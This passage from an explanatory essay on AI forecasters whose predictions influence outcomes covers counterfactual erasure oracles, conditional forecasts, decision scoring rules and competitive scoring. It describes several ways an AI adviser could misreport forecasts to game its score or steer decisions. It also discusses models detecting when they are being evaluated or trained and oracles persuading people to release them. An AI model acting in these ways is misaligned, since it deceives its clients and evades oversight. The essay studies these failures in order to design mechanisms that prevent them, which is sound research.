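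Hiding all the forecasts at once would solve this, but that would almost never happen by chance. If five advisers each erased 5% of their answers independently, all five would erase their answers to the same question about once in 3.2 million questions. To hide them together, the advisers would have to share a single random draw, and competing companies have little reason to agree to withhold advice from their clients at the same moments. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against responding to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle's forecast accounts for this, it will describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

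Other people's forecasts don't always contaminate the results, however. A client who wants to know what difference this adviser makes should treat newspapers, prediction markets and rival advisers as background, because they will be there whether or not the adviser makes a forecast. The problem is serious when the other forecasters are so similar to the adviser that withholding the adviser's forecasts changes almost nothing.

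Rubi and Johannes consider training an oracle to describe a world with no oracles at all, which would prevent this kind of leak. But we can't collect outcomes from such a world, and it would differ from ours in ways that matter. For example, a forecast for a world where nobody can build advanced AI would be little help in choosing a policy to delay advanced AI. They conclude that some counterfactuals we don't know how to train for are safer than the ones we do know how to train for.

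### One model with many users

The most similar forecaster is another copy of the same model. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about the audit bill, and the developer independently erases each answer with a probability of 5%. About 50 answers stay hidden, but the other 950 or so people read nearly the same forecast. The forecast then affects the bill's fate almost as much as it would have if no answers had been erased.

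This can restore the reward for steering. In the release example, a version that gives everyone a 70% forecast scores slightly better than one that gives everyone the honest 60%. If only a small fraction of the answers are hidden, the 70% version keeps nearly all of that advantage on the hidden ones. A developer who compares the two versions by their scores on hidden answers will therefore tend to keep the one that steers.

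When the draw selects the audit bill, the model must withhold its forecast from everyone, not just one person, until the committee has voted. Rubi and Johannes point out that people who want an answer will rephrase the question or break it into parts. The model would therefore also have to decline to say how many members will vote for the bill, whether its sponsor will need to amend it, and perhaps whether to buy shares in an auditing firm.

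A specialist service with a fixed list of questions could probably do this. It would have to hide the answers to related questions together, so it would get fewer independent observations than hidden answers. If its 200 questions concern 40 events, a 5% draw hides about two events a year. For a general-purpose chatbot, the method looks close to unworkable, because people can ask about the bill in countless ways and almost any useful reply hints at its chances.

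### Whether the system can tell which answers count

If a system could tell when people were going to read its answer, training would no longer constrain that answer. A published answer always earns zero, so the score would neither encourage nor discourage steering events, and any other tendency the system had could determine the answer. Published answers are trustworthy only because the system must choose them without knowing whether they will be scored.

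Drawing the lot after the model answers is a strong safeguard, because nothing in the question can then reveal whether the forecast will be hidden or published. Most worries about AI systems behaving differently under test concern prompts that look like tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the internal activity of language models distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, but across six models a judge found no stated awareness of being evaluated in more than 93.9% of responses. A model's explanations would therefore be a poor guide to whether it had guessed it was being tested. Erasure avoids this problem as long as hidden and published questions come from the same stream.

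Operators can undo this safeguard by making exceptions. If they never erase answers about security incidents, a system can learn that such answers never count. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that language models can detect *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so a model might also recognize training without any clue from the question. This matters more if the developer runs the question through the network again to train on an erased answer than if the score applies to the answer the system originally gave. The study does not show that any model uses this ability to change its forecasts.

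### What the training leaves open

Even perfect erasure guarantees only that training rewards good predictions of what happens when nobody reads the forecast. Rubi and Johannes list several kinds of system that would earn the same scores but behave differently in other situations.

The system might know that people usually read its answers but still describe what would happen if nobody did, or it might believe that nobody ever reads them. The second kind would be safer, because a system that doesn't know it has influence can't plan to use it. It would also be much harder to build, since a capable model could work out its situation from simple facts, such as the fact that machines can make predictions. Erasure is more likely to produce the first kind, which understands its influence accurately but has no reason to use it on the question at hand.

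The system might still benefit from using its published forecasts to influence later questions. Suppose the adviser publishes a forecast in March that calms investors, then gets a question about the same companies in May. If the draw erases the May answer, the score still depends on a market that the March forecast helped to calm. A system that optimizes its total score could therefore gain by biasing its published forecasts to make later questions easier. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that the system optimizes only its score on the current question, which is why their design shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. Training that updates on each question separately doesn't reward such planning, but choosing among versions by their long-run record can, as experiments by Krueger and colleagues showed.

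A system might also reason about its copies. If 950 copies are answering the same question in public, a hidden copy may conclude that they will all decide as it does. It could then choose the forecast that would improve its score if all of them gave it. Rubi and Johannes hope that ordinary training produces systems that ignore such connections, but a system that considered them could get the same scores whenever the connections made no difference. Rubi and Johannes know of no training method that reliably produces a forecaster indifferent to its influence in all these ways.

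Erasure also does little to offset other rewards. Exaggerating by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected Brier loss of a scored answer. If only 5% of answers are erased and scored, the expected penalty is 0.0005 per question. If the developer also rewards the adviser for pleasing its clients, even a tiny gain in approval from each published exaggeration would outweigh that penalty. The argument that erasure removes the incentive to influence events holds only if published answers earn no reward.

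### Warnings that cannot wait

Some forecasts are too important to withhold. If the adviser produces 200 warnings like the one about the coding agent and withholds the 10 picked by the draw, about six more incidents will occur than if it had published them all. A company that knowingly withheld a correct warning would find that hard to explain to the affected customers.

A commenter on Armstrong's contest suggested "erasure insurance", which would pay clients on the rare occasions when they get no answer. That could work for an investor who misses a trade, but not when the harm falls on other people or is something money can't make up for.

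A developer could also hide urgent answers less often, at a rate of 1% instead of 5%, and multiply their scores by five so that each question still counts equally on average. The scores would be noisier, and about two of every 200 urgent warnings would still be hidden. Exempting urgent questions completely would avoid that, but then nobody would ever test the adviser on the questions people react to most strongly.

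*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a method that doesn't require withholding any answers. The answer is erased only inside the world model that the system uses to work it out. The system calculates what would happen if nobody read the answer, and then people read it. This suits emergencies, but it gives up the main advantage of real erasure, which is that the developer can compare the answer with what actually happened. If the system is wrong about what would happen if nobody read the answer, no outcome will reveal the error.

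### Limiting what an answer can convey

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, people read and score every answer, but the system can only choose from a short list of permitted replies. If the only options are "yes" and "no", the system can't compose a message that persuades someone to release it. A series of harmless replies can still add up to a harmful message, so the system must optimize only the score for its next reply, and people should settle that score before they ask for another.

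Restricting a system to a few possible answers doesn't stop its forecasts from affecting what they predict. Suppose the adviser on the model release may say only 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. If nobody heard the answer, 60% would have the lowest expected loss. Once people hear it, the expected loss is 0.24 for 60% and 0.22 for 80%, so the adviser says 80%. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognize this problem and recommend asking such a system only questions for which announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. They think the worst questions to ask are those where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. The funding round is one of these, because even if the system could say only "10%" or "90%", its answer would still determine whether the lab got its money.

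A short list prevents the kind of influence that comes from a vivid story, like the essay that preceded the fall in share prices in February 2026, because an adviser limited to a single number can't attach a story to it. But the adviser also can't explain its reasoning, so readers lose one of the few ways they have to judge whether to trust the number.

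## Forecasts that depend on what the reader does

A counterfactual oracle's answer describes what happens if nobody reads it, but someone making a decision usually wants to know what will happen under each option. A *conditional forecast* is a set of forecasts, one for each action the readers might take. For example, a legislator would ask how likely serious AI incidents are to become more common next year if the audit bill passes, and how likely if it fails.

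Forecasters in other fields already do this. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, which predicts future temperatures separately for several levels of air pollution. Adviser C, whose warning about the coding agent scored badly, could have said "80% if you do nothing, 20% if you fix the fault". After the company fixed the fault, the second figure would have applied, and C's expected loss would have been 0.16 instead of 0.52.

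### When each answer has one correct value

Let p_a be the adviser's forecast of an event's probability if people take action a, and let q_a be the event's actual probability if they do. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, q_a is the same whatever the adviser announces, so the only correct forecast is p_a = q_a.

A conditional forecast can be correct even when no ordinary forecast is. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example in which someone intervenes whenever the forecast is above 50%. The event has an 80% chance without the intervention and a 25% chance with it. As in the earlier intensive care example, no single forecast is correct, but "80% if you don't intervene, 25% if you do" is correct whether or not the person intervenes.

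Boeken and colleagues prove that this separation is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee a correct forecast. Their condition can be shown in a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. If the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action, and nothing else affects both the action and the outcome, a correct conditional forecast exists however people react. If even one route goes around the action, people could react in ways that make every conditional forecast wrong. The proof puts someone on that route who reacts so as to falsify whatever the adviser announces, like the committee chair who only wanted to embarrass the adviser.

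A conditional forecast can still be correct even if it affects the outcome other than through the action it is conditioned on. If people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast, a correct one exists, for the same reason as with ordinary forecasts. But to find it, the adviser still has to work out how people would react to each possible announcement, which conditioning on the action was meant to avoid.

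### Routes around the vote

AI policy has many such routes. Suppose the adviser announces a 30% chance of a serious incident next year if the audit bill passes and a 60% chance if it fails. Labs and investors will read this forecast along with the committee members. A lab that sees the 60% figure may tighten its security whether or not the bill passes. A rival may rush a release before the law takes effect, and investors may move their money away from the labs that look most exposed. All of these reactions can change the chance of an incident even if no votes change.

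For example, suppose the labs' caution makes the chance of an incident if the bill fails 0.72 − 0.2p, where p is the forecast for that case. The only correct forecast is then 60%, and it is correct partly because the adviser announced it. The slope is −0.2, so by the limit given earlier for the Brier loss, the effect of the labs' caution alone could make the best-scoring report wrong by up to 10 percentage points.

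Conditioning therefore helps more when more of the forecast's influence passes through the named choice. Nearly all of it probably does when a company asks whether its own coding agent will delete data with or without a fix. For questions about the national rate of AI incidents or total investment in AI, much of the influence probably passes through other people's choices. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may be hard to justify in practice.

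The adviser could include the other reactions in the conditions, forecasting incidents for each combination of the vote, the labs' spending on security and the timing of a rival's release. Three yes/no conditions require 8 forecasts and ten require 1,024, and only one forecast in each set can be checked against what happens. The legislator, who controls only the vote, would also need to know how likely the other conditions are, and those probabilities may depend on what the adviser publishes.

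Another way to limit a forecast's influence on the outcome is to forecast only the near future. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 forecasts with horizons so short that new health measures would hardly affect the results. That works for an epidemic because many of next week's patients have already caught the virus. It works less well for a release date or a committee vote, which a few people can still change in the final week.

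Conditional forecasts also don't give an insurer the single overall risk it needs to set a price. If π is the chance that the bill passes, the overall risk in the example is 0.3π + 0.6(1 − π), and the forecast may change π. Forecasting π well is a different skill from forecasting what a bill will do. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from proposed AI laws, tests language models on both. Information about preceding events made all three models better at predicting which bills would pass but worse at predicting the direction of a bill's impact. A good record of predicting votes is therefore weak evidence that conditional forecasts will be accurate.

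### "If it passes" and "if we pass it"

Conditional forecasts can also mislead when the same circumstances influence both the decision and the outcome. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a serious security lapse at an AI lab becomes public this spring.

| | Chance that the bill passes | Risk of an incident with the bill | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse comes to light | 90% | 50% | 60% |
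| No lapse | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The bill lowers the risk by 10 points in both cases. But the chance of an incident is 31% if the bill passes and 21% if it fails, because a lapse has come to light in more than half of the cases in which it passes. A legislator who read the difference between those figures as the bill's effect would vote against it, even though it lowers the risk.

Futarchy is a proposal to make decisions by comparing betting markets that are each conditional on a different choice. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* objects that such markets show correlation, not causation. In its example, Tesla's board compares bets on the company's share price if it fires Elon Musk with bets on the price if it keeps him.

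The separation also fails when the bill's passage and the incident share a cause, such as a lapse. Suppose the adviser's forecast persuades the committee to pass the bill 60% of the time, instead of 20%, when there has been no lapse. The correct probability of an incident if the bill passes then falls from 31% to 21%. The bill works exactly as before, but a larger share of the cases in which it passes now involve no lapse.

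The adviser can avoid this by including the shared cause in the question, for example by asking about the bill's effect given that a lapse has come to light, but only if the adviser knows about that cause. Boeken and colleagues extend their results to forecasts that take such background facts into account. Alexander suggests asking an AI forecaster directly for the causal effect, since it can interpret that question even if nobody can word a bet that captures the effect, but concedes that there is no fully reliable way to grade the answer.

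### The policy that nobody tries

Even if the separation holds perfectly, people can check the forecast only for the option they choose. This limit would matter a great deal under the scheme Abaluck (2026) proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. AI evaluators with access to a lab's code and training runs would estimate the risk of specific disasters if the lab continued its planned work. A high enough estimate would trigger a pause, and the lab could resume work once the forecast risk of resuming fell.

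Abaluck wants each question to be as precise as a betting contract. One sample question is conditional on OpenAI deploying its future GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. Forecasters estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. If the forecast risk is high enough to stop that deployment, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

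The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that an adviser can exploit this. Boeken and colleagues adapt their example, which we retell here as a choice between two policies for halving serious AI incidents. Mandatory audits have a 50% chance of success, and a voluntary code has a 25% chance. The committee adopts whichever policy the adviser says is more likely to succeed, and the adviser's score is the Brier loss on the forecast for that policy alone.

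- If the adviser reports both chances honestly, the committee adopts the audits. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25.
- If the adviser reports 20% for the audits and 25% for the code, the committee adopts the code. The expected loss is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, or about 0.19.

The adviser does better by misdescribing the audits, while the committee's chance of success falls by half. The adviser's record also looks flawless, because the only forecast anyone can check is the 25% for the code, which is correct.

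Misreporting improves the adviser's score in this way whenever the worse policy's chance of success is further from 50% than the better one's. If the audits had a 90% chance and the code 60%, the honest report would score best. The danger is therefore greatest when the best policy is also the most uncertain. A new kind of regulation is often more uncertain than leaving things as they are. An adviser can even get the best possible score by steering the reader to a policy that is certain to fail, because the expected loss is then zero.

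In a market that pays people for improving on the current forecast, an expert can profit by lying even without steering the decision toward a question that is easier to predict. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two developers. The market forecast gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% earns nothing by being honest, because the manager hires B, whose forecast was already correct. If the expert instead pretends that B is incompetent, the manager hires A and the expert profits from correcting A's figure.

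Abaluck's evaluators would face a similar temptation if regulators ranked them by their average loss on the questions that resolved. An evaluator unsure about a new model could avoid a difficult question by forecasting a risk just above the threshold for a pause, because the pause would cancel the question. Abaluck proposes testing evaluators on more frequent events, such as release dates, which would measure their skill but not remove the temptation.

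### Why no ordinary score fixes this

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule can ensure that an adviser's expected score is highest only when they report honestly on every option. Suppose two advisers agree that the audits have a 50% chance, but one believes the code has a 25% chance and the other believes 10%. Both honest reports lead the committee to adopt the audits, so only the audits' outcome is observed. Because the advisers agree on the chance of that outcome, each report has the same expected score whichever adviser submits it. No rule can therefore make the first adviser strictly prefer reporting 25% and the second strictly prefer reporting 10%.

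The 2025 theorem by Boeken and colleagues drops the assumption that readers pick the best-looking option, and it shows that even the forecast for the adopted policy may be wrong. Suppose the committee adopts the code only if the adviser gives it a 30% chance, and otherwise adopts the audits. The honest report still has an expected loss of 0.25, while reporting 30% for the code has one of 0.05² + 0.1875 = 0.19, so the adviser does best with a forecast that is 5 points too high. This committee is contrived, but the theorem also covers committees that give every option some chance of adoption. The theorem applies to any proper scoring rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy question can score better than a correct forecast of a hard one.

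*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) finds a related conflict in AI agents that must state how confident they are before acting. If reporting high confidence gets the agent permission to act, the report affects more than the agent's accuracy score, so the agent may do best by misstating its confidence.

The theorem covers rules that use only the forecast for the adopted policy and the outcome that followed. All known remedies require more information.

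### Choosing at random

If some options would never be tested, the decision maker can give every option some chance of being chosen. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which question that will be, they neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by picking the question at random and giving more weight to questions that were less likely to be picked.

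For policies, let π_a be the probability that the committee adopts policy a. Once the outcome is known, the adviser's loss is

(p_a − y)² / π_a.

If a policy has a 5% chance of adoption, the loss on its forecast is multiplied by 20 when the committee adopts it. The low chance and the larger weight cancel on average, so the expected loss is the sum of the ordinary expected losses for all the policies, as if the committee had tried every one. The adviser can no longer gain by changing which policy the committee adopts.

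Suppose the committee adopts the better-looking policy with 95% probability and the other with 5%. The honest report now has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Reporting 20% for the audits adds (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09 to that loss, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying. A truly random draw also solves the problem of shared causes, because a security lapse can't affect the result.

Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of guarantee requires every option to have some chance of adoption. The committee can set the probabilities after reading the forecasts, as long as the adviser believes that no option will be ruled out.

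With a lottery, the committee must sometimes adopt a policy it thinks is worse. In the example this seems a minor drawback, since it lowers the average chance of success only from 50% to 48.75%. It would be unacceptable if one of the options were to release a model that might help someone start a pandemic. Reducing that option's probability to 0.1% makes the lottery safer but multiplies the financial loss by 1,000 when the option is drawn. Chen and colleagues show that the most a decision maker might have to pay grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero.

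Most of the evidence against a dishonest adviser also comes from rare draws. An adviser who misdescribes the audits has an average loss of about 0.20 in the 19 out of 20 decisions where the committee adopts the code. An honest adviser has a higher average loss, about 0.26, in the 19 out of 20 decisions where the committee adopts the audits. Lying raises the dishonest adviser's loss mainly in the remaining decisions, where it averages 6.8. A client would therefore need a long series of decisions to be confident of catching the lie.

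A legislature would also probably not choose a statute by lottery after an adviser has told it which one is better. The formula requires the actual probability of each choice, which can't be known just from the fact that the votes are uncertain. Boeken and colleagues note that it is unclear whether anyone can estimate the required weights without bias. The method is much better suited to a company that decides every week which customers receive a new safeguard first.

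### Paying for success

A client who can't choose at random can give the adviser a stake in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study a firm that asks an expert which action to take and then follows the recommendation. In the simplest scheme, the payment is

c × u,

where u is the value of the result to the client and c is a positive constant. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the adviser expects 0.5c from recommending the audits and 0.25c from recommending the code, so it recommends the audits.

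This scheme gives the adviser no reason to state the right probability, since the payment is the same whether it says 50% or 90%. Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by selling the adviser shares in the client's success at a rising price. Suppose each share pays $1 if the policy succeeds, and the adviser can buy any quantity p between 0 and 1 for a total of p²/2 dollars. Once it has bought p shares, the next fraction of a share is priced at p dollars per share, so the adviser buys until p equals its estimate of the chance of success, and the quantity it buys reveals its forecast.

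The adviser's profit is p·y − p²/2. If the recommended policy succeeds with probability q, the best purchase is p = q, and the expected profit is q²/2, or 0.125 for the audits and 0.031 for the code. Doubling the profit gives y − (p − y)², which is one point for success minus the Brier loss. In this simple case, one extra point for success is enough to stop the adviser from favoring the easier policy.

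The scheme reveals little beyond the recommended action's expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, in general, a client who wants the best recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about that value. A committee might also want to know whether a policy risks a small failure or a disastrous one. If the committee pays extra for accuracy about this risk, the adviser may recommend a policy because its results are easier to predict. The scheme also doesn't test forecasts for policies the adviser rejects.

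Boeken and colleagues show how to elicit more detail about the chosen option if the client knows that the expected values of any two options differ by more than some amount Δ. The score is then

u + Δ × S′,

where u lies between 0 and 1 and S′ is an ordinary accuracy score on the same scale. Greater accuracy can never be worth more than Δ, so it can't make up for getting a worse option adopted.

Suppose one policy is equally likely to prevent all incidents or none, and another reliably prevents 45% of them. Their expected values are 0.50 and 0.45. On a Brier score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, correct forecasts earn an average of 0.75 for the first policy and 1 for the second. The adviser's total is the expected value plus Δ times this score. With Δ = 0.04, the totals are 0.53 and 0.49, so the adviser does best if the client adopts the first policy. If the client wrongly assumed that the values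 differed by more than 0.25 and set Δ = 0.25, the totals would be 0.6875 and 0.70, and the adviser would do best by misdescribing the better policy.

The client must therefore know how much the options differ in value before learning the value of either. Boeken and colleagues think this may be reasonable for a "high-risk, high-reward" choice, such as a risky operation. When two policies may be almost equally good, Δ has to be tiny, and so does the reward for careful forecasting.

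Paying an adviser for success also requires a way to measure it. A company can use profit, but members of a legislature disagree about how to weigh safety against economic growth. If they settle for the number of reported incidents, the adviser gains by recommending a policy that discourages reporting. The developer may also have its own stake, since an AI lab whose model advises on regulating AI labs could gain or lose far more from the law than from the adviser's fee.

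The scheme also doesn't account for ways the forecast can affect success other than through the named choice. Boeken and colleagues show that payment by success guarantees an incentive for correct forecasts only if the separation holds. Otherwise, the adviser gains by announcing whatever makes success more likely. In the earlier funding round example, an adviser with a fixed share in the lab's success would do best to announce 100%. The lab might be happy with that forecast, but it would mislead the investors who read it.

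### Subtracting the unpredictability

The other remedy from Boeken and colleagues is their estimate of the squared gap, described earlier for a single forecast, which subtracts the event's own uncertainty so that easy questions have no advantage. For conditional forecasts, the client groups the cases by the action people took. If people took action a in n_a of n cases, and the event happened in a share r_a of those, the penalty is the average over all cases of

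(r_a − p_a)² − r_a(1 − r_a)/(n_a − 1).

Suppose 20 companies use the same coding agent. The adviser forecasts a 20% chance of an incident at a company that installs a safeguard and a 50% chance at one that doesn't. Six of the 12 companies that install it have an incident, as do six of the eight that don't. The penalty is 0.09 − 0.023 = 0.067 for the companies with the safeguard and 0.063 − 0.027 = 0.036 for those without it. The average over all 20 companies is about 0.055, equivalent to a typical error of about 23 percentage points.

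This method doesn't require knowing the probability of each choice or agreeing on a measure of success. It also works when forecasts have some influence outside the named choice, provided a correct forecast exists.

But it doesn't fully solve the problem of options that nobody tries. In the example with two policies, the honest report and the misleading one both have an expected penalty of zero, because each is correct about the policy the committee adopts. The adviser no longer gains by lying, but it loses nothing by lying either. If both policies have some chance of adoption, the best report is always the one that is honest about both.

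Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round of retraining produces a correct conditional forecast if the separation holds, people take each action at least some of the time, and there is enough data and a suitable model. Later rounds leave the forecast unchanged, so it doesn't drift from one fixed point towards another as the funding-round forecasts did.

### Why one statute is not enough

The correction divides by n_a − 1, so it requires at least two comparable outcomes for each action that people take. No other formula could avoid this requirement. Any score based on one outcome has one value if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so its average is a linear function of the event's probability, q. The squared gap, (p − q)², also contains q², which is the probability that the event happens in both of two independent cases, so estimating it requires two cases.

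With only two cases, the penalty is weak evidence about an adviser. One who correctly forecasts 50% is equally likely to get a penalty of 0.25, if the outcomes agree, or −0.25, if they differ.

A legislature that votes on an audit bill sees only the outcome of the option it chooses. A lab that releases a flagship model in June will never find out what would have happened if it had waited until September. The client could look for similar cases, such as audit bills in several US states, but these are comparable only if the event has the same probability in each and the outcomes are independent. State bills differ in wording and in the companies they affect, and legislators who vote later have seen what happened elsewhere.

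Incidents in different states are also unlikely to be independent, because people everywhere use the same few AI models. Suppose 20 states pass the same bill and one faulty model then causes incidents in all of them. The share r_a is 1, the correction term is zero, and the penalty is (1 − p_a)², the ordinary Brier loss. If no state has an incident, the correction term is also zero and the penalty is again the ordinary Brier loss. If all the states always have the same outcome, 20 states provide no more information than one, and the adviser has the same incentive as before to favor whichever policy is easier to predict. Competition between advisers, the subject of the next section, can remove that incentive without repeated outcomes.

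## Scoring forecasters against one another

In the previous section's example, an adviser improved its score by persuading a committee to choose a voluntary code over mandatory audits. The audits had a 50% chance of success and the code only 25%, but the code's result was easier to predict. Suppose the committee now consults two advisers and scores each on how much better it predicts than the other. If the committee adopts the code, both advisers face the easier question, so neither gains an advantage over the other by steering the committee towards it.

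Hudson turns this idea into a *joint scoring rule*. Every adviser forecasts the result of every policy, and the committee adopts one. Each adviser's score is its own accuracy score for that policy minus the average of the others' scores. Take two advisers who report p and r for a policy whose true chance of success is q. Under the Brier loss, the expected advantage of the adviser who reports p is

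[(r − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (r − q)² − (p − q)².

Subtracting one forecaster's score from another's on the same event cancels the event's own uncertainty, q(1 − q), which removes the reward for choosing an easy question. The comparison also works with a single outcome, because the subtraction cancels the q² term that kept one outcome from revealing the squared gap between a forecast and q.

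*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) credits Kilgour and Gerchak with a 2004 relative scoring rule that pays each forecaster its own score minus the group's average, so the payments always add up to zero. Hudson later applied the same principle to advisers whose forecasts determine what their client does.

### The theorem and the decision rule it needs

Relative scores alone don't ensure honest forecasts, because two advisers could tell the same lie. If both give the audits 20% and the code 25%, the committee adopts the code and both advisers score zero. Whether either adviser could gain by giving a different forecast depends on how the committee handles disagreement.

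Under Hudson's main decision rule, the committee judges each policy by the most favorable forecast it receives and adopts the one that looks best. If one adviser departs from the shared 20% forecast and honestly gives the audits 50%, the committee adopts them. The other adviser's forecast is then 30 points too low, so the honest adviser gains 0.09. The rule also discourages exaggeration. If one adviser gives the code a 60% chance, the committee adopts it, but the other can report the true 25% without changing the decision and gains about 0.12.

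Hudson proves that this works for two or more advisers, provided they all know the true probabilities. Complete honesty is an equilibrium, so no adviser can do better by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the committee adopts the policy it would choose if it knew the truth, and every adviser is honest about that policy. The proof starts from the fact that an honest adviser never expects a score below zero, whichever policy the committee adopts. Since the scores add up to zero, every adviser must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. But any lie that changes the decision gives some adviser an opportunity to raise its expected score above zero, as in the two examples, so it can't be part of an equilibrium.

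The theorem avoids Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result, which concerns a single adviser. Unlike payment for success, it also doesn't require the committee to assign a numerical value to each outcome.

Hudson proves that any rule that treats all advisers, policies and outcomes alike, and can achieve this result whatever the client's preferences, must have this form, apart from an extra term that depends only on the other advisers' forecasts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes a similar result from 2008 for betting schemes in which everyone stakes the same amount. Any such scheme that rewards honesty, breaks even, treats bettors alike and pays them less when a rival improves must take one particular form based on a proper scoring rule. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest advice are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers have to build them in.

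The decision rule is harder to accept than the score, because advisers make mistakes and the most favorable of several forecasts is usually too favorable. If ten advisers have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest forecast will be about 15 points too high on average. In a decision about whether to release a dangerous model, following the rule would mean trusting the most reassuring adviser.

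With two advisers, the committee can average their forecasts instead, as long as its preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With more than two, averaging can prevent any single adviser from changing the decision. Suppose ten advisers all give the audits 10% and the code 25%. Even if one switches to 100% for the audits and 0% for the code, the averages are only 19% and 22.5%, so the committee still adopts the code. Hudson shows that picking one adviser at random and following its advice solves this, because an honest adviser then has some chance of getting the audits adopted.

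The method can also handle long lists of options. A bill with ten yes/no details has 1,024 possible versions. Hudson proves that a client can find the best one in ten rounds by splitting the remaining versions in half each round and asking what would result from continuing the search in each half.

### Policies that nobody adopts

The theorem guarantees honesty only about the adopted policy. If the committee adopts the audits, an adviser is not penalized for misjudging or misdescribing the code.

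Hudson points out that very large lies are risky, because a rival could expose them by getting the neglected policy adopted. This protection can be weak. Suppose an adviser forecasts a 0% chance of success for the code, when the true figure is 25%. To get the code adopted, a rival would have to rate it above the audits' 50%, an error of more than 25 points. The adviser's error is exactly 25 points, so exposing the lie wouldn't improve the rival's relative score under the Brier loss. It would under the log score, which gives a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty if the code succeeds.

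The committee could reward honesty about every policy by always adopting one on which the advisers disagree. This works only if the advisers all know the exact probabilities. If their estimates had even slight errors, they would disagree about every policy, and the committee's choice would be arbitrary.

Randomizing is more practical with competing advisers. Chen and colleagues showed that a client with one adviser must give every option some chance of adoption to reward honesty. Hudson proves that a client with competing advisers can randomize among only the options it would be willing to risk if it knew the truth, and still reward honesty about all of those. A committee could then rule out releasing a model that might help someone start a pandemic, knowing that the option was too bad to try but not exactly how bad.

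### A test in a toy environment

Hudson tested competition in a toy environment, with no language models or real events. A neural network with random weights stood in for the world. Given one of eight actions and eight numbers describing the situation, it output the probabilities of eight outcomes. A simulated user with random preferences chose among the actions and was more likely to pick those that the forecasts made look good. The training deliberately encouraged steering by accounting for how each change to a forecast would affect the user's choice.

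Without competition, the forecasters became very accurate about the actions the user chose, because they had steered the user toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit leveled off. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the user's benefit both kept rising.

Hudson used either an exact copy of the forecaster as the rival or a second forecast from the same network with different parts randomly switched off. The forecaster can learn from competing with an exact copy, even though they always tie, because training is based on how a small change in one forecast would alter the score while the copy's forecast stays fixed. Any resulting change in the user's choice affects both scores equally, which leaves only the effect on accuracy.

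A second experiment began with forecasters that had already learned to steer, and competition reduced the steering. Competing against an exact copy worked about as well as ending the reward for steering, and competing against a slightly different forecaster worked faster and further. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains if the user chooses an action on which the two differ. The main results held under several changes to the setup, including averaging the forecasts and using the Brier score instead of the log score.

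These results show that the mechanism can work when its assumptions hold. In the toy world, forecasts could affect outcomes only through the user's choice, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when investors or rival labs react to a forecast directly.

### Ordinary forecasts

The theorem concerns conditional forecasts, but tournaments mostly ask ordinary questions, such as whether a lab will release a model by June 30. Relative scores can fail there, as a short calculation in the straight-line model shows. (The calculation is not Hudson's.)

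Suppose the public reads only one adviser's forecast, p, while a rival privately reports the baseline, b. The true chance becomes f(p) = b + α(p − b). The chance has moved away from the rival's figure by α(p − b), and it still falls short of the adviser's figure by (1 − α)(p − b). The adviser's expected advantage is therefore

α²(p − b)² − (1 − α)²(p − b)² = (2α − 1)(p − b)².

If α is below one half, this is negative for every report except b, so honesty is best. If α is above one half, it is positive and grows with the distance from b, so the best report is either 0% or 100%, whichever is further from b. The adviser's extreme forecast pulls the chance more than halfway towards itself, so it is still wrong but closer than the rival's.

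On an ordinary question, the rival gives only one figure, and the adviser can move the outcome away from it. Conditional forecasts avoid this because the rival gives a separate figure for each policy and can be right whichever policy the committee adopts.

The table compares the two kinds of scoring for a model release with a baseline of 60%.

| Influence α | Best report, ordinary Brier loss | Resulting chance | Best report against an honest rival | Resulting chance |
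|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 84% | 0% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 0% | 12% |

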